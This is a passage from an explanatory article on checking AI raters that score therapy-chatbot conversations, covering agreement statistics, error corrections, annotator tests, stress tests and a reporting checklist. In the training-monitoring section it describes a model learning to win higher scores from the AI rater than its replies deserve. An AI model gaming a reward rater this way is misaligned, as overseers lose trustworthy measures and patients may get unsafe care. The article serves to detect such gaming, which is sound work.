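Reducing two scores to a preference also loses information. When Schmidgall and colleagues compared the AI rater's scores with the psychiatrists' on the same transcripts, the rank correlation was 0.58 for the trained model's interviews and 0.57 for the untrained model's. The AI rater could therefore tell better interviews from worse ones to some extent, which is not apparent from the negative kappa.

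| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters choose between categories, and no category is very rare |
| Gwet's AC1 | Raters choose between categories, and one is much more common |
| Rank correlation | Only the order of the scores matters, as in most training |
| Krippendorff's alpha | There are several raters, and some haven't rated every conversation |
| Intraclass correlation | Raters give numerical scores, and their size may matter as well as their order |

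Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can treat ratings of 2 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5, which suits a scale like the CTRS.

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and Badawi and colleagues used two. One measures consistency and the other absolute agreement:

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

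absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

There are k raters and n conversations. MSR reflects how much the conversations differ in average score, MSC how much the raters differ in average score, and MSE the remaining variation.

In the earlier example, an AI rater scores every session two points above the clinician. If it gives three sessions 4, 5 and 6 and the clinician gives them 2, 3 and 4, then MSR is 2, MSC is 6 and MSE is 0. Consistency is a perfect 1, but absolute agreement is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33. Because the two versions can give such different results, a paper has to state which one it used. Geijer and colleagues also cite a suggestion to use at least 30 observations and three raters.

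### Rare safety failures

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare failures, because a rater that misses all of them can still have high accuracy. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that the rater flags, and specificity is the share of safe conversations that it doesn't flag.

In an invented case, an AI rater flags 5% of 1,000 conversations. Earlier comparisons with clinicians put its sensitivity at 0.60 and its specificity at 0.99. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

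true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.59 ≈ 6.8%

About 68 conversations are therefore unsafe. The rater catches 41 of them, misses 27 and wrongly flags 9 safe ones. Its accuracy is 96.4%, but a rater that never flagged anything would be 93.2% accurate.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity came from 50 unsafe and 200 safe conversations that clinicians had labelled. The method of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10% for the true rate. A specificity of 0.99 means that two of the 200 safe conversations were falsely flagged. If four had been, the corrected rate would be 5.2%.

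Clinicians would get an interval about as narrow by labelling 250 random conversations themselves, without an AI rater. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate an AI rater must be for the correction to make better use of human labels than this. If the rater's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven AI raters they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

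Finding 50 unsafe conversations is also hard, since a random sample of 250 would contain about 17. A developer can search for more, because the correction allows unsafe conversations to be more common in the labelled set than in normal use, as long as the rater recognizes them equally well in both. Searching only among conversations the rater flagged would invalidate the estimate, because it would find only unsafe conversations the rater had caught.

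### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures sets a threshold for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the AI rater represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. In this test, at least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.

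With clinicians A, B and C, the test starts by leaving out A. For each conversation, it compares how closely A's label and the AI rater's label match those of B and C. It then calculates the share of conversations in which the AI rater matches at least as well as A, and the share in which A matches at least as well as the AI rater. Ties count for both. The AI rater beats A if a significance test supports this statement:

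AI rater's share > A's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of AI labels. The test repeats the comparison, once with B left out and once with C left out, and adjusts for the multiple comparisons. The AI rater passes if it beats at least half of the clinicians.

Suppose that in 100 conversations the AI rater matches B and C more closely than A does in 20, less closely in 22, and equally well in 58. Counting ties for both, the AI rater's share is 0.78 and A's is 0.80. If ε is 0.1, the AI rater's share is above the required 0.70, but not by enough to rule out chance, so it doesn't beat A. If ε is 0.2, the required share falls to 0.60 and the AI rater easily beats A. A developer should therefore choose ε before seeing the results. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring the AI rater to beat more than half of the human raters when the stakes are high.

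Few of the therapy studies could run this test. TherapyGym had two practitioners, and the intake study had one psychiatrist per transcript. Even with more clinicians, it's hard to get the same ones to label everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item (three, for example), replaces one with the AI rater's label and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by up to a tenth. If the clinicians' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the AI rater included may fall to 0.56.

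Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that about 100 items were often enough to check a model's labels. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47.3% when each used its best prompting technique. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on spotting homework is weak evidence that the model can spot guided discovery.

Both tests assume that the judgement people share is the right one. If clinicians all overrate warm replies, an AI rater can pass by doing the same. If clinicians barely agree, there is no shared judgement for the AI rater to match. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement among the six clinicians who compared replies to Reddit posts, described earlier, was below 0.2 for both safety and overall preference.

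### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Sometimes a developer only needs an average, such as how well a chatbot sets an agenda across thousands of conversations. Prediction-powered inference estimates it by taking the AI rater's average and subtracting the rater's typical error, which a small human-labelled sample reveals:

estimate = AI average on the unlabelled conversations − average of (AI score − clinician score) on the labelled ones

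Suppose an AI rater gives 5,000 conversations an average score of 3.6 for agenda setting. Clinicians and the AI rater both score another 100 conversations, and the AI rater's scores are 0.5 higher on average. Subtracting 0.5 from 3.6 gives an estimate of 3.1 for the average score clinicians would have given the 5,000 conversations.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also give a formula for the margin of error. If the clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, their 100 labels alone give a margin of 0.24. If the differences between AI and clinician scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the AI scores one of 1.1, the combined margin is:

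1.96 × √(0.6²/100 + 1.1²/5000) ≈ 0.12

Without the AI rater, clinicians would need to label about 375 conversations to be this precise.

The invented rater is a very good one, though, with scores that correlate with the clinicians' at about 0.87. A poor rater can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the AI scores an adjustable weight, λ:

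estimate = λ × AI average on the unlabelled conversations + average of (clinician score − λ × AI score) on the labelled ones

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the clinicians' scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI rater is biased. With the best λ and plenty of AI labels, the estimate is as precise as one based on 1 / (1 − r²) times as many human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the AI and human scores. TherapyGym's rater had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with its practitioners. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, 100 clinician labels combined with AI labels would give the same precision as about 146 clinician labels alone, which is helpful but far from enough to replace the clinicians.

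The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled conversations come from the same source, and that the developer chose the rater and its prompt without using the labels. If the labelled set contains unusually many failures, the result is biased. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as the rater's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

Both methods correct averages, not individual labels. Knowing that a rater scores half a point too high on average doesn't show which of the accountant's four conversations it ranked wrongly. These methods can make a paper's results more accurate, but they don't correct the reward used in training.

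### Comparing a model before and after training

Correcting AI labels for the rater's errors can make a comparison of two models much less accurate if the correction assumes the same error rates for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI raters mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's ratings put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

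The rater, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect rater scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. J is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so when J is small, a slight error in the numerator causes a much larger error in the result.

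With separate human labels for each model, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was ahead, but the estimate was about three times the true difference. Fiedler concludes that when J is very low, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better correction.

The versions of a therapy model before and after training may differ in style as much as Gemma and Qwen do. If clinicians label conversations from only one version, the developer can't tell whether the AI rater judges conversations from the other equally well.

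### Stress tests

Comparisons with clinicians are expensive, so it makes sense to look for obvious faults first. The table lists five inexpensive tests.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the same conversation several times | Random variation in the scores | A mistake the rater makes every time |
| Swap the order of two replies | A preference for the first or second position | A preference for length or style |
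| Plant a mistake in a good transcript | Failure to notice that kind of mistake | Mistakes nobody thought of planting |
| Use a rater from another model family | Tricks that work only on the training rater | Tastes that both raters share |
| Use a simulated patient not used in training | Skills that work with only one simulator | Human behaviour that every simulator lacks |

Reese and colleagues averaged their agreement figures over 25 runs of each AI rater. Averaging gives a steadier estimate, but training often uses a single rating, so a developer also needs to know how much the runs differ. For GRPO, the most useful figure would be how often a second rating changes which of the four conversations ranks highest.

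Repeatable ratings can still be wrong. For example, a rater that always picked the first reply, regardless of quality, would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that AI raters can have a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and still have a severe position bias.

Planted mistakes come closest to testing what matters in therapy. A developer could take a clinician-approved transcript in which the accountant says she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up and the therapist asks about suicide, then make a copy in which the therapist suggests an early night instead. The rater should score the copy lower. Because the two transcripts are otherwise identical, the test also resembles the close comparisons in GRPO fairly well. In the reverse test, the developer adds only clinical-sounding phrases, and the score should stay the same, as it roughly did for TherapyGym's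 rater.

A clinician should also confirm that each altered transcript reads naturally and contains a real mistake. Afrasyab tested how models handle missing information by automatically shortening users' messages. Of the 33 shortened messages Afrasyab audited, 24 stopped in the middle of a word, which may have alerted the models that something was missing. Planted mistakes are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so tests that use them are likely to overstate a rater's sensitivity.

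A second AI rater is useful mainly for revealing disagreements, because agreement between AI raters is weak evidence that they are right. Afrasyab's four AI raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 across 200 answers. On the 50 answers that three physicians also rated, the AI raters' agreement with the physicians' majority was only 0.20 to 0.43. Agreement even among many AI raters can't show that clinicians would agree with them or that the therapy would help anyone.

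New simulated patients have a similar limit, since one of Suh and colleagues' writing assistants improved with unfamiliar simulators but not with people.

### Repeating the check during training

TherapyGym's safety flags are a good example of how a rater's error rates can go out of date. In the validation conversations, the counts that Huang and colleagues published give a sensitivity of 0.859 and a specificity of 0.785. The rater later found violations in 13% of its judgements of the trained model. Correcting that figure with the earlier error rates gives:

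(0.13 + 0.785 − 1) / (0.859 + 0.785 − 1) ≈ −0.13

A violation rate can't be negative, and the clinicians put it at 20%, so the rater must have raised far fewer false alarms than in the validation. It must also have missed a larger share of violations. It flagged about 10 where the clinicians found about 16, so even if every flag was right, its sensitivity was at most about 63%.

These are small numbers. The validation also used other therapist models and a different simulated patient, so training may not be the only cause of the higher miss rate. But a developer relying on the validation would have believed that the rater missed 14% of violations, when it missed at least a third of the finished model's violations.

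At regular points in training, clinicians could score about 50 random conversations from the current model, and the developer could track the average gap between their scores and the AI rater's. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error for the gap is about 0.17 points. A gap that keeps growing suggests that the model is learning to get higher scores from the AI rater than its responses deserve. The clinicians should also read some of the conversations with the highest rewards, where undeserved scores are most likely. The developer should analyze these separately, because they aren't typical of the model.

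If the random sample includes complete groups, it can also show whether the rater still ranks conversations correctly. This check matters more as the model improves and its conversations become more alike.

### What a paper should report

Fiedler's checklist for AI-rated results covers the statistics, including the correction, the confidence intervals and the rater's error rates for each model. For a therapy or intake model, readers also need to know who the clinicians were and what they saw. At a minimum, a paper should report:

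- the definition of each judgement, and the AI rater's exact model, version and prompt
- how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what they knew about the conversations, and whether they helped write the scoring guide
- which therapist model and which patients produced the labelled conversations, at what stage of training, and how the researchers chose them
- for each judgement, how well the clinicians agreed with each other and how well the AI rater agreed with them, by the same measure
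- for yes-or-no judgements, the four counts behind the agreement figure, with the rater's sensitivity and specificity
- whether the results are raw or corrected AI ratings, with margins of error that include uncertainty about the correction
- separate error rates for the untrained and trained models
- the results of repeated ratings, swapped order (if the rater compares replies) and planted mistakes
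- clinicians' ratings of the final model, and whether its patients were simulated or human
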